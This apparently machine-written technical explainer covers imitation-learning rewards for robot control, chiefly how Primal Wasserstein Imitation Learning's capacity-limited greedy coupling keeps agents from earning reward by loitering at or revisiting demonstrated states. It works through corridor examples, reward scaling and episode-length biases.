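# Imitation rewards that let each demonstration state be matched only once per episode

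## Imitation rewards and the problem of revisiting matched states

An imitation reward measures, at each step, how closely a learning agent's state, or its state and action together, match something in a recorded demonstration. Researchers use such rewards to train robots and simulated bodies on tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score. The simplest imitation rewards credit the agent for being near a demonstrated state no matter how often it has already been there, so it can stop at one such state, or circle among a few, and collect full reward without ever doing the task.

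Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent might be the controller of a robot arm. At each step it observes a state, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and picks an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network with some randomness in it. An episode is one attempt of T steps, after which the environment resets, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, so it does not favour one behaviour over another with the same return.

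Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of human feedback. An expert can score the agent's behaviour directly or demonstrate the task, in which case the discrepancy between the agent's behaviour and the demonstration becomes the learning signal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) favours demonstrations on practical grounds, because preferences are hard to put into a mathematical function and an optimiser can exploit that function in unwanted ways. An imitation reward reduces the first difficulty more than the second, since the agent is still optimising a function.

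A demonstration here is a list of D samples, each of which is a recorded state, or a state together with the action the expert took there. The expert is whoever produced the recording, either a person or an already trained program. The obvious way to use the list is to train a network to output the expert's action in each recorded state, but small mistakes then carry the agent into states the expert never visited, where the network makes larger mistakes. An imitation reward instead lets the agent practise and find its own way back towards the demonstration when it drifts.

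### The support reward

The support of a distribution is the set of points where it puts any probability at all. A support reward depends only on how far the agent is from the nearest demonstration sample:

$$r(s) = f\Big(\min_{j} d(s, s^e_j)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $s^e_j$ is the j-th demonstration sample, $d$ measures the distance between states, and $f$ is any decreasing function of that distance. If the samples include actions, $d$ compares state-action pairs.

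*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) uses the negative distance directly as the reward. One version of the method in *Get Back Here* (2023) does the same with straight-line distance, which has the advantage that it does not have to be learned before the agent starts training.

*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) learns a reward based on a similar idea. It fixes a neural network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. If the second network's squared error L on a pair is large, the pair is probably unlike anything in the demonstration. The reward is $\exp(-\sigma L)$, with σ chosen so that the expert's own pairs score close to 1.

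Wang and colleagues motivate this with a thought experiment. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would do in that state, and 0 otherwise. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state and there are finitely many actions, an agent trained on this reward would imitate the expert exactly. The argument is valid, but it requires knowing the expert's choice in every state and giving no reward for near misses. In practice, a support reward relies on a finite set of samples and gives partial credit based on distance. Often the demonstration is a video, so there are also no actions to compare.

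### Standing still in a corridor

For example, an expert walks from one end of a corridor with positions 1 to 5 to the other and visits each position once, so the demonstration has five samples. An episode also has five steps. The reward at each step is exp(−distance to the nearest sample), computed from position alone.

| Behaviour over five steps | Reward per step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert exactly | 1 | 5 |
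| Stand at position 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Go back and forth between positions 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Follow the expert, 0.2 off at every step | about 0.819 | about 4.09 |

An agent that stands still at the start earns the same return as one that imitates the demonstration perfectly. But a learning agent wobbles, overshoots and arrives late. With a tracking error of 0.2 per step, and assuming no error while standing, the return for following the demonstration drops to about 4.09, so standing still earns more.

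So the exploit only has to match the return of perfect imitation and be easier to learn. In the corridor, it is very easy to learn. Suppose the agent starts at position 1 and either stays or steps forward on each of the next four moves. All 16 possible episodes earn a return of 5, but only one reaches the end of the corridor, so the reward gives the agent no reason to step forward rather than stay.

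Changing the shape of $f$ doesn't help. With the plain negative distance, following exactly and standing still both earn 0, while following with the 0.2 error earns −1. Discounting doesn't help either, since it shrinks the rewards of all these behaviours in the same proportion.

Including actions in the comparison helps somewhat, because an agent that stands still where the expert stepped forward no longer matches the sample exactly. Whether this is enough depends on how heavily the distance weighs actions and on how episodes end, as an older example shows. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's and the agent earns reward for pairs that look like the expert's. They observed that a common form of this reward is never negative, which encourages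 an agent to loop or make tiny movements near the expert's states, collecting reward without attempting the task. A footnote traces this behaviour to 1999 work on reward design.

Their example has three states. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The looping agent makes the same first move, returns to the first state, and repeats the move before going to the goal. The classifier gives the backward move a reward close to zero because it is unlike the expert's moves, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With their values (about 0.30 for the first move, 0.477 for the move to the goal, and a discount of 0.99), the expert's return is about 0.77 and the loop's is about 1.06. The expert's return would be higher only if the reward for the first move were less than about 0.01.

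That example involves two separate effects. First, the agent can collect the reward again for the same move. Second, reaching the goal ends the rewards, so a reward that is never negative encourages the agent to delay reaching it. Kostrikov and colleagues correct the second effect by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the uncorrected reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected algorithm learned quickly. These results are good evidence about episode endings but weaker evidence about revisiting, which causes trouble in the corridor even with a fixed episode length and no goal state.

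The comparison by Dong and colleagues comes closer for fixed-length episodes. They trained agents from scratch on nine simulated manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with two expert demonstrations per task and no task reward. Agents trained with their support reward had a success rate of zero on every task. Agents trained with a reward computed from an optimal matching between the whole episode and the demonstration (described below) succeeded between 2.5% and 97% of the time, depending on the task. Dong and colleagues argue that the support reward fails because it gives high credit to states that are near some expert state but at the wrong phase of the task, such as initial states. This is roughly the same problem as standing at position 1, though they infer it from the gap in scores.

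The same support reward did well in their offline experiments, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never acts during training. On six maze-navigation datasets it totalled about 404 points, against 385 for the matching-based reward. A plausible reason is that an offline learner can't explore to find the loitering exploit. It stays close to the behaviour in its data, and if the data contain little loitering, there is little to reinforce.

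### Comparing how often, as well as where

The support reward ignores how often each state is visited. The expert spent one fifth of its time at each of the five positions and the agent spent all of its time at position 1, but both stayed on the support of the demonstration.

Treating each episode as a distribution of visited states preserves the frequencies. Each of the agent's T steps has mass 1/T and each of the D demonstration samples has mass 1/D, so both sets sum to 1. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a distribution as a policy's statistical "footprint", and the version built from a single episode as a "bag of states", because it records which states occurred but not their order.

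The standard way to compare two such bags is to measure how much work it would take to turn one into the other. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses the traditional picture of moving earth, in which the agent's T steps are piles of dirt and the D demonstration samples are holes to fill. A coupling is a plan for moving the dirt, written as a table θ with T rows and D columns, where θ[i, j] is the amount moved from pile i to hole j. Each pile contains 1/T of the dirt and must be moved completely, so each row sums to 1/T. Each hole holds exactly 1/D of the dirt, so each column sums to 1/D.

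The cost of a coupling is the total distance travelled, weighted by the amount moved. The optimal coupling is the cheapest one, and its cost is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance:

$$W_1 = \min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{D} d(s_i, s^e_j)\, \theta[i,j]$$

(The subscript 1 means that distances enter as they are; other versions raise them to a power first.)

The weight of an agent step can be split between demonstration samples. With five agent steps and four samples, each step has a weight of 0.20 and each sample has a capacity of 0.25, so the first step matched to a sample leaves 0.05 of capacity that another step has to fill.

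In the corridor, the agent that stands at position 1 has all five piles of dirt there. One pile fills the hole at position 1 without moving, and the other four must move 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions, so the Wasserstein distance is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2. For the agent that follows with an error of 0.2, each pile moves 0.2 to its own hole, so the distance is 0.2. The support reward was higher for standing than for imperfect following, but the Wasserstein distance favors following, with a distance one tenth as large.

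The column condition limits how much dirt each hole can take. Without it, every pile goes to the nearest hole, however much dirt is already there. Dadashi and colleagues describe the support reward as moving dirt into holes of infinite capacity.

Some common measures of difference between distributions compare probabilities point by point and break down when the distributions hardly overlap. Zhu and colleagues point out that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distinct single points is infinite, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance between them is the distance from one point to the other, which is useful information early in training, when the agent is nowhere near the demonstration. However, the underlying distance $d$ still has to be chosen, and a poor choice changes which states count as a good match. Treating the demonstration as a bag of states also discards their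 order, so an agent that walked the corridor backwards from 5 to 1 would match it perfectly.

Timing is also a problem, because the optimal plan depends on where all the piles are, and the agent produces them one at a time. *Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime* (Dadashi and Hussenot, 2020), a less technical account of the method, explains that the exact distance can't be computed until the agent has finished its trajectory, so the rewards couldn't be computed until then either.

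Robert Dadashi, Léonard Hussenot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin released Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) in June 2020 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2021. PWIL keeps the limit on how much each demonstration sample can be matched, and does the matching as the episode goes along. It matches each new step of the agent to the nearest demonstration samples that still have mass left, so a used-up sample gives no more reward until the next episode.

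Even with this limit, an agent that stays at position 1 still earns some reward for being fairly close to position 2. How well does the limit stop an agent from collecting reward by staying put or coming back? And how much does it hurt an agent that is doing the task, when there are only a few demonstrations to use up, or when the task branches and the demonstrations include both branches?

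## How primal Wasserstein imitation learning uses up the demonstrations

PWIL has to reward the agent after every step, but the optimal coupling, which matches steps to demonstration samples with the smallest total distance, can't be computed until the episode ends. Suppose a demonstration has two samples on a line, at positions 1 and 4, and the agent has two steps, the first at position 3. If the second step is at position 1, the optimal coupling matches the first step to the sample at 4, a distance of 1. If the second step is at position 4, the optimal coupling matches that step to the sample at 4 and the first step to the sample at 1, a distance of 2. The distance assigned to the first step therefore depends on where the agent goes next.

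One solution is to assign rewards only after an episode ends. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that do this by computing the finished episode's optimal coupling with a demonstration, which suits learning from recordings. Dadashi and colleagues object that waiting can be a problem when episodes are long or the agent learns while it acts. Their own agent updated its networks every four steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The objection is practical rather than fundamental, since such agents usually learn from a store of past steps, and a program could add each episode to the store only once it ends.

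### The greedy coupling

PWIL instead fixes each step's row of the coupling as soon as the step happens, and never revises it. For step i, the greedy coupling $\theta^g$ chooses the row that minimises the distance moved:

$$\theta^g[i,:] = \arg\min_{\theta[i,:]} \sum_{j=1}^{D} d\big((s_i,a_i),(s^e_j,a^e_j)\big)\,\theta[i,j]$$

No entry of the row may be negative, and the row must satisfy two constraints:

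$$\text{(a)}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{D} \theta[i,j] = \frac{1}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\quad \sum_{i'=1}^{i-1} \theta^g[i',k] + \theta[i,k] \le \frac{1}{D} \;\text{ for every sample } k$$

Constraint (a) makes the step place all of its mass. Without it, the minimization would move no mass. Constraint (b) is the capacity limit. The mass that earlier steps have put into sample k, plus the mass this step adds, can't exceed 1/D. Without (b), PWIL would reduce to the support reward.

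The minimisation has a simple solution, which is to put the step's mass into the nearest sample until that sample is full, then into the next nearest, and so on until the step has no mass left. There is always enough room, because before step i the earlier steps have used (i − 1)/T of a total capacity of 1, leaving at least 1/T. At the last step exactly 1/T remains, so that step must fill all the remaining capacity, however far away those samples are.

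By the end of a full episode, every row of the greedy plan sums to 1/T and every column to 1/D. The plan is therefore a coupling, and its cost is never below the Wasserstein distance, so an agent that brings the greedy cost close to zero also brings the distance close to zero. A high greedy cost does not imply a large distance, because a bad early match can also raise the cost.

### The algorithm line by line

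The inputs are the D demonstration samples, a learning agent, and the number of episodes, N. The agent can be almost any reinforcement learning program that accepts a reward after each step.

1. At the start of an episode, copy the whole list of samples and give each copy a mass of 1/D. Put the environment back in a starting state.
2. In state s, take the action a that the policy picks, and observe the next state s′.
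3. Give this step a mass of 1/T and set its cost c to zero.
4. In the copied list, find the sample nearest to the pair (s, a).
5. If the step has at least as much mass as that sample, fill the sample completely. Add the sample's mass times the distance to c, subtract the sample's mass from the step's, and delete the sample from the copied list. If the step still has mass, go back to line 4.
6. If the sample has more mass than the step, it has room for everything the step has left. Add the step's remaining mass times the distance to c, reduce the sample's mass by the same amount, and set the step's mass to zero.
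7. Turn the cost into a reward, r = f(c), where f is a decreasing function. Give the agent s, a, r and s′ to learn from, and go on to the next step until the episode has run for T steps.

Dadashi and colleagues call the deletion in line 5 a "pop-out". It affects only the copy, so line 1 restores the full demonstration at the start of the next episode.

The reward depends on the agent's path within the episode, but the reward function stays fixed throughout training. If an agent produced the same sequence of states and actions in its first and last episodes, it would earn the same rewards both times. In an adversarial method, the reward for a given episode changes during training because the classifier keeps learning from the agent's behaviour.

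Before training in the original experiments, Dadashi and colleagues filled the agent's store of past steps with 50,000 state-action pairs from the demonstrations, all labelled with the maximum reward, and repeated pairs to reach that number. If the demonstrations contain only 50 samples, each appears about 1,000 times. The capacity limit does not apply to these entries, which don't record whether an agent has already used up the sample. They serve as examples of good behaviour at the start of learning, while the rewards for the agent's own steps still come from the algorithm above.

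### From cost to reward

For the simulated bodies in their main experiments, Dadashi and colleagues used this reward:

$$r_i = \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{\beta\, T}{\sqrt{|S|+|A|}}\; c_i\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost the algorithm has added up for step i, and T is the number of steps in a full episode. |S| is how many numbers describe a state, and |A| how many describe an action. The constant α is the largest possible reward, which a step earns if its cost is zero, and β controls how fast the reward falls as the cost rises. "Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" uses α = β = 5 for all six tasks, after trying 1, 5 and 10 for each constant.

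Each step has a mass of only 1/T, so in a long episode its cost is small even when its match is poor. Multiplying by the factor T corrects for this and gives the average distance from the agent's state-action pair to the samples it was matched with, weighted by the mass each sample received.

The square root has to do with how they measure distance. They join the state and the action into one list of numbers, take the difference from the sample in each coordinate, and divide it by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that coordinate in the demonstrations. The result is the standardised Euclidean distance:

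$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{|S|+|A|} \left(\frac{x_k - y_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation puts metres, radians and torques on a common scale, so each error is measured relative to how much the expert's values varied. When Dadashi and colleagues left this step out, performance dropped in every task except Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot.

If every coordinate is off by one standard deviation, the distance is exactly $\sqrt{|S|+|A|}$, which cancels the square root in the reward. With β = 5, the exponent is then −5 for any body, however complex, and the reward is about 0.03 out of 5. The reward rises to about 0.41 if every coordinate is off by half a standard deviation, and to about 3.03 if every coordinate is off by a tenth of one.

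In Humanoid, a task from the widely used simulation library Gymnasium, a two-legged body has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the state in the current version has 348 numbers and the action has 17, one torque for each controlled joint movement. If all 365 coordinates differ from the expert's by the same amount, the actions contribute less than 5% of the squared distance. Adding actions to the comparison therefore does little to discourage loitering in a body like this, unless the loitering agent's actions differ from the expert's by many standard deviations.

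The reward is always positive, so an agent loses reward when an episode ends early. In Humanoid, an episode ends when the torso's height leaves the range of 1.0 to 2.0, which normally means the body has fallen. An agent that falls at step 300 of 1,000 leaves 70% of the demonstration's capacity unfilled and earns nothing for the remaining 700 steps. This helps in a task that depends mostly on staying upright. However, a shortened episode doesn't produce a complete coupling, so its transport cost is no longer covered by the upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

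The formula, and β in particular, needs adjusting whenever the distance changes. When Dadashi and colleagues trained a simulated hand to open a door from video alone, they used distances between learned 32-number summaries of the images, set β to 1 and dropped the square root. *FOCUS* (2026), which uses PWIL as a baseline for a newer imitation method, compares pairs of successive states because the expert's actions are not available. Its PWIL reward has the same maximum of 5, but β is 2 for a four-legged body and 1 for the other three bodies. *FOCUS* chose these values from 1, 2 and 3 using the same random seeds as its evaluation, so the results may make PWIL look slightly better than it is.

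### An example with two steps and four samples

Dadashi and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an episode of T = 2 steps and D = 4 samples. Each agent step has a mass of 1/2 and each sample a mass of 1/4, so each step has to fill two samples. They leave out actions and use the simpler reward exp(−c). They give no numbers for the distances, so suppose the samples are at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the agent is at position 1 and then at position 3.

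| Agent step | Nearest sample left | Distance | Mass moved | Step's mass left | Mass left in samples 1 to 4 | Step's cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at position 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, at position 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2, at position 3 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | 0 |
| 2, at position 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |

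Each step has a transport cost of 1/4 and earns a reward of exp(−1/4), or about 0.78. The agent is exactly on a demonstrated position both times but doesn't earn the full reward of 1, because each step is matched to two samples at different positions and the agent can't be on both. At the second step, position 2 is as close to the agent as position 4, but the first step already used up its sample.

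Every move in this example empties a sample, so line 6 of the algorithm is never used. It is used when the agent takes more steps than there are samples. If the agent takes five steps with the same four samples, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 again, each of the first four steps puts its full mass of 0.20 on its own sample at a cost of 0 and leaves 0.05 of that sample's mass unmatched. The fifth step has to use all four remainders, at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its cost is 0.05 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.30, an average distance of 1.5, even though the agent is at a demonstrated state.

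### Running time

To compute one reward, the program measures the distance from the agent's state-action pair to each of the D samples, which takes time proportional to (|S| + |A|)D. Then it searches for the nearest sample, once for each sample that the step's mass reaches. Dadashi and colleagues put the number of searches at D/T, rounded up, and give these running times:

$$\text{one step: } O\left((|S|+|A|)D + \frac{D^2}{T}\right) \qquad \text{one episode: } O\big((|S|+|A|)DT + D^2\big)$$

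The figure for a single step is an average. In the five-step example, D/T rounds up to 1, but the last step needs four searches to fill the four gaps. The figure for the whole episode still holds, because every search either empties a sample, which can happen at most D times, or uses up a step's mass, which can happen at most T times. An episode therefore needs at most T + D searches.

For Humanoid at its current size, with 550 samples, the distances take about 200,000 coordinate comparisons per step, or 200 million in an episode of 1,000 steps, which a modern processor can handle easily. An exact solver for the optimal coupling is slower. Zhu and colleagues give its running time as proportional to N³ log N for two sets of N points, but they also describe faster approximations whose time per pass grows with N². Speed is therefore a weaker reason to prefer the greedy coupling than the fact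 that it provides rewards during the episode.

### How many steps a sample can absorb

In PWIL, each demonstration sample can absorb T/D agent steps, which is its capacity divided by the mass of one step. The common summary that the agent can match each demonstrated state once per episode is therefore exactly true only when T = D. A step and a sample then have the same mass, so each step takes one whole sample. Dadashi and colleagues point out that in this case the algorithm simply finds the nearest sample and removes it.

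The difference matters in their main experiments because they kept only one of every 20 recorded steps, beginning at a random point near the start of each demonstration. They did this to make data so scarce that simply copying the expert's actions would fail. As a side effect, each remaining sample has a much larger capacity.

The episode length in Humanoid is 1,000 steps by default. Gymnasium's version history puts the increase to 1,000 at version 1 of the robot tasks, before the version 2 tasks that Dadashi and colleagues used. EnvPool, another library that runs these tasks, lists the same maximum for Ant, a four-legged body. Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves to a target, is the exception. Gymnasium gives it only 50 steps, and Dadashi and colleagues kept every recorded step for it. Assuming that the expert's recordings run to full length, the capacities are:

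| Task | Demonstrations | Steps per episode, T | Samples, D | Agent steps per sample, T/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Reacher | 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Reacher | 11 | 50 | 550 | about 0.09 |
| Humanoid or Ant | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Humanoid or Ant | 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Humanoid or Ant | 11 | 1,000 | 550 | about 1.8 |

Each sample is matched once per episode in only one row of this table, Reacher with a single demonstration. With 11 Reacher demonstrations, a single agent step uses up 11 samples. With one Humanoid demonstration, the agent can match the same sample 20 times before using it up. The baseline in *FOCUS* is in between because it has eight demonstrations and also keeps one step in 20. If its episodes last 1,000 steps, it takes 2.5 agent steps to use up each sample.

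A capacity of 20 steps per sample matches the expert's pace, since the expert took 20 steps to get from one kept sample to the next. An agent moving at that pace spends roughly 20 steps nearer to one sample than to its neighbours, which fills that sample's capacity. But the reward doesn't require the agent to spread those steps out. An agent could reach the sample and hold still there for 20 steps, and PWIL would treat all 20 as perfect matches if the action matched too. In Humanoid, where a step lasts 0.015 simulated seconds, that pause would take up 0.3 seconds of a 15-second episode.

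The capacity limit ensures that agent steps have filled every demonstration sample by the end of a full episode, but those steps may have been far from the samples they filled. The agent can skip a demonstrated state and accept a lower reward for it, so Dadashi and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that pop-outs "enforce the agent to visit the whole support", meaning all the demonstrated states.

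### Waiting where the expert waited

The capacity limit applies to each demonstration sample, and several samples can record the same state. If the expert walks from position 1 to position 3 and waits there, a five-step demonstration has samples at 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Position 3 then has three fifths of the total capacity, so an agent can spend three of its five steps there at full reward. The limit applies to the agent's total time near a state, whether in one stay or several.

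The agent also gets more reward for waiting. If it walks on to positions 4 and 5 instead, its last two steps must be matched to the two unused samples at position 3, at distances of 1 and 2. PWIL therefore gives less reward for leaving a position sooner than the expert did, even if the expert stayed there only out of hesitation.

Dadashi and colleagues used this in the door task. An episode there lasts up to 200 steps but ends as soon as the door opens, which would normally discourage an agent that earns a positive reward at every step from opening it. They treat the expert as staying in the final state until step 200. If a person opened the door at step 120, for instance, the last 80 steps would be spent in that state, which would hold 40% of the demonstration's mass. An agent that opens the door can match that mass at little or no distance, while one that stays in front of the closed door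 has to match it from further away.

Repetition in the demonstration works the same way as waiting. Humanoid's state leaves out the body's horizontal position by default, so a running expert returns to nearly the same states with every stride, and each return can add another sample to the demonstration. The agent can therefore be rewarded for returning to these states about as often as the expert did. If each distinct state could be matched only once, the agent could not earn full reward for running.

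Keeping only one step in 20 makes this allowance uneven. With a single 1,000-step demonstration, a 30-step pause leaves one or two samples, depending on where the selection started, so the agent can wait at full reward for 20 or 40 steps. A 10-step pause is equally likely to leave one sample, which allows a 20-step wait, or none. If several demonstrations contain the same pause, their random starting points tend to average out this unevenness.

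## Calculations: what revisiting still earns

In the corridor, an agent with a support reward earned as much by standing at position 1 as by following the expert perfectly. PWIL's capacity limit breaks that tie. The proof is short when the episode has as many steps as the demonstration has samples (T = D), because each agent step then removes exactly one sample.

### The highest possible return

Let $d_i$ be the distance between the agent's i-th step and the sample that this step removes. Without discounting, the return is

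$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha\, e^{-\beta d_i}$$

where β absorbs the scaling for the size of the state and action. No single reward can exceed α, so the return can't exceed αT, and it equals αT only if every distance is zero.

If an agent earns αT, each of its steps removed a separate demonstration sample identical to it, and no samples are left at the end. Each state therefore appears equally often in the agent's steps and in the demonstration samples.

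Conversely, an agent that visits exactly the states in the demonstration, in any order, earns αT. Each time it arrives at a state, an unused copy of that state remains, because only earlier visits to that state can have removed copies.

With or without discounting, the maximum return requires every distance to be zero, so an agent that stands still can earn it only if the expert stood still for the whole demonstration.

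The argument requires a distance that is zero only between identical states. The standardised Euclidean distance meets this requirement as long as every coordinate varies in the demonstrations. A distance learned from images may not, because if the network gives a closed door and a slightly open one the same numbers, an agent can substitute one for the other without losing reward.

If T and D differ, the agent has to spend the same share of its steps in each state as the demonstration does to earn the maximum reward. This may be impossible, as with five steps and four different samples. An agent also can't reproduce a recording exactly if its starting position varies between episodes. When the agent can't earn the maximum, what matters is how the reward ranks imperfect episodes.

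For T = D, a weaker guarantee covers near misses. A step further than δ from its sample loses at least $\alpha(1 - e^{-\beta\delta})$. If the return falls short of αT by an amount L, the number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{\alpha\,(1 - e^{-\beta\delta})}$$

With α = β = 1, an agent that misses the maximum by 0.5 can have at most one step that is more than half a position from its sample. With β = 0.1, the bound is 10 steps, so it does not constrain a five-step episode.

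### The corridor with a capacity limit

The same corridor, with α = β = 1, gives these returns:

| Behaviour over five steps | Distances to the samples removed | Return with the limit | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert exactly | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the expert, 0.2 off at every step | 0.2 each time | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Walk to position 3 and stop | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3.50 | 5 |
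| Walk to position 2 and stop | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.55 | 5 |
| Go back and forth between 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2.29 | 5 |
| Stand at position 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.57 | 5 |

Following the demonstration imperfectly now earns far more than standing still. Going back and forth earns less than stopping at position 2, because each return to position 1 takes the agent further from the remaining samples.

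The limit also helps an agent that can't yet reach the end. An agent that stops at position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 earns a return of 1.57, 2.55, 3.50, 4.37 or 5, respectively. Each extra position adds between 0.63 and 0.98, so an agent that gets a little further by accident earns more and can learn from it.

An agent that stays at position 1 still earns one point for its exact match, plus 0.57 in partial credit for four positions it never visited. The size of the partial credit depends on β.

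### How quickly the reward has to fall

With β = 0.1, standing at position 1 earns 4.13, walking to position 3 and stopping earns 4.72, and following the demonstration with an error of 0.2 earns 4.90. The limit still ranks these behaviours correctly, but the gaps are small enough that a learner with noisy return estimates could easily miss them.

The general case is a geometric sum. Let N samples lie in a line with a gap g between neighbours, and let the agent stand at the first one for N steps. Its distances are 0, g, 2g and so on, so with α = 1 it earns

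$$\sum_{m=0}^{N-1} e^{-\beta g m} = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta g N}}{1 - e^{-\beta g}}$$

A perfect follower earns N. Once N is fixed, only the product βg matters. Doubling the spacing has the same effect as doubling β.

| β × gap | Standing still, as a share of the maximum, 5 steps | The same, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 63% |

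In a long episode the sum levels off at $1/(1 - e^{-\beta g})$, which is close to 1/(βg) when βg is small. With βg = 0.1, standing still forever earns about as much as following perfectly for 10 or 11 steps. So if a recording moves steadily away from its start, the longer it is, the less standing still earns compared with following it to the end.

Keeping only some of the recorded steps weakens this a little. If the demonstration keeps one step in 20, each sample can be matched to 20 agent steps, and the next sample is 20 times further away. With βg = 0.1 between the original steps, an agent that stays at the first sample earns the same reward as 23 steps of perfect following, up from 10.5. Most of that comes from the first 20 steps, which earn full reward.

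Making β very large doesn't solve the problem. With β = 10 in the five-step corridor, an agent that follows with an error of 0.2 earns only 0.68, while one that stands still, again assumed to do so without error, earns almost exactly 1. Standing still therefore earns more again, as it does for any β above about 8. β has to be large enough that the next position is clearly a worse match, and small enough that an agent with ordinary tracking errors still earns some reward.

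A running body repeats the same cycle of postures, so the distances to unused demonstration samples don't keep growing as they do in a corridor. Suppose an agent's state and action stay at the average of all the demonstration samples for a full episode. In each coordinate, the samples' root-mean-square distance from this average is one standard deviation, so the average distance is at most $\sqrt{|S|+|A|}$, which the original reward formula divides out. Since the exponential is convex, the average reward is at least the reward at the average distance, so this motionless agent earns an average of at least $\alpha e^{-\beta}$ per step.

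That floor is 0.7% of the maximum with β = 5, the value Dadashi and colleagues chose, and 37% with β = 1, the smallest value they tried. These figures are lower bounds, and a real body might be unable to hold the average posture. Still, the calculation suggests that their choice of β did much to discourage loitering.

### Uneven matches

The exponential also changes which imperfect episodes get higher returns. Take two agents with two steps each and α = β = 1. The first agent's distances are 0 and 3, so its return is 1 + e⁻³, or about 1.05. The second agent's distances are 1 and 1, so its return is 2e⁻¹, or about 0.74. The first agent has the higher return despite its larger total distance (3 versus 2). Training can therefore raise the return while increasing the total distance, which the method is meant to reduce.

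The same reversal occurs in the corridor. An agent that walks exactly to position 3 and stops has a total distance of 3 and earns 3.50, while one that goes all the way with an error of 0.4 at every step has a total distance of 2 and earns 3.35. This comparison is a little unfair because the agent that stops made no errors on the way. If it also has an error of 0.4 at each step while walking, and then stays 0.4 beyond position 3, it earns only 2.76.

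The reversal becomes more serious when the rest of the task is long and hard. Suppose an agent has followed the expert exactly so far, and the ten remaining samples lie at distances 1 to 10. If it stops, its remaining distances add up to 55 and its remaining rewards to 0.58. If it goes on but drifts 4 units sideways from the expert's path, the distances add up to 40 and the rewards to only 0.18. Going on earns more reward than stopping only if the agent brings its error below about 2.8 units. This is because no step can lose more than α, however far away its sample is, so beyond a few units extra distance barely lowers the reward.

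Using the negative distance as the reward would remove this problem. With full-length episodes and no discounting, the agent with the lower total greedy cost would always have the higher return. An agent standing at position 1 would earn −10, and one following with an error of 0.2 would earn −1. But an agent that could end the episode after its first step would lose at most 0.2, which is less than it would lose by following. PWIL's exponential reward is always positive, so it creates the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode.

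### Rewards for staying in the episode

Positive rewards encourage an agent to prolong the episode, and negative ones encourage it to finish early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these problems survival bias and termination bias, and proposes to fix them with a reward that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents trained with such rewards in adversarial imitation learn to end the episode early, because the classifier easily recognises their behaviour early in training and most rewards are therefore negative.

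In PWIL, the agent earns a positive reward at every step, even after it has used up all the nearby mass. This matters a great deal if completing the task ends the episode, but not if every episode has the same length, because every agent then collects T rewards.

Suppose an episode can last up to T = 10 steps, but a step at position 5 opens a door and ends it. The expert's recording has five samples, at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so each sample can be matched to two agent steps. An agent that copies the expert collects five rewards of 1. An agent that spends two steps at each of positions 1 to 4 and then opens the door collects nine. The capacity limit allows this because it divides all 10 possible steps among the samples, although the expert took only five.

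The usual correction treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent enters and never leaves. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) replace the final transition with one into an absorbing state, then add a transition from that state to itself with an action of zero. They do this for both the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues mark the absorbing state with an extra number that is 1 after the episode ends and 0 before, and set the absorbing state's other numbers to zero.

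Both halves of the correction matter in PWIL. In the door corridor, extending the recording to 10 steps gives one sample at each of positions 1 to 4 and six at position 5. Extending the episode lets the agent keep collecting rewards at position 5 until step 10.

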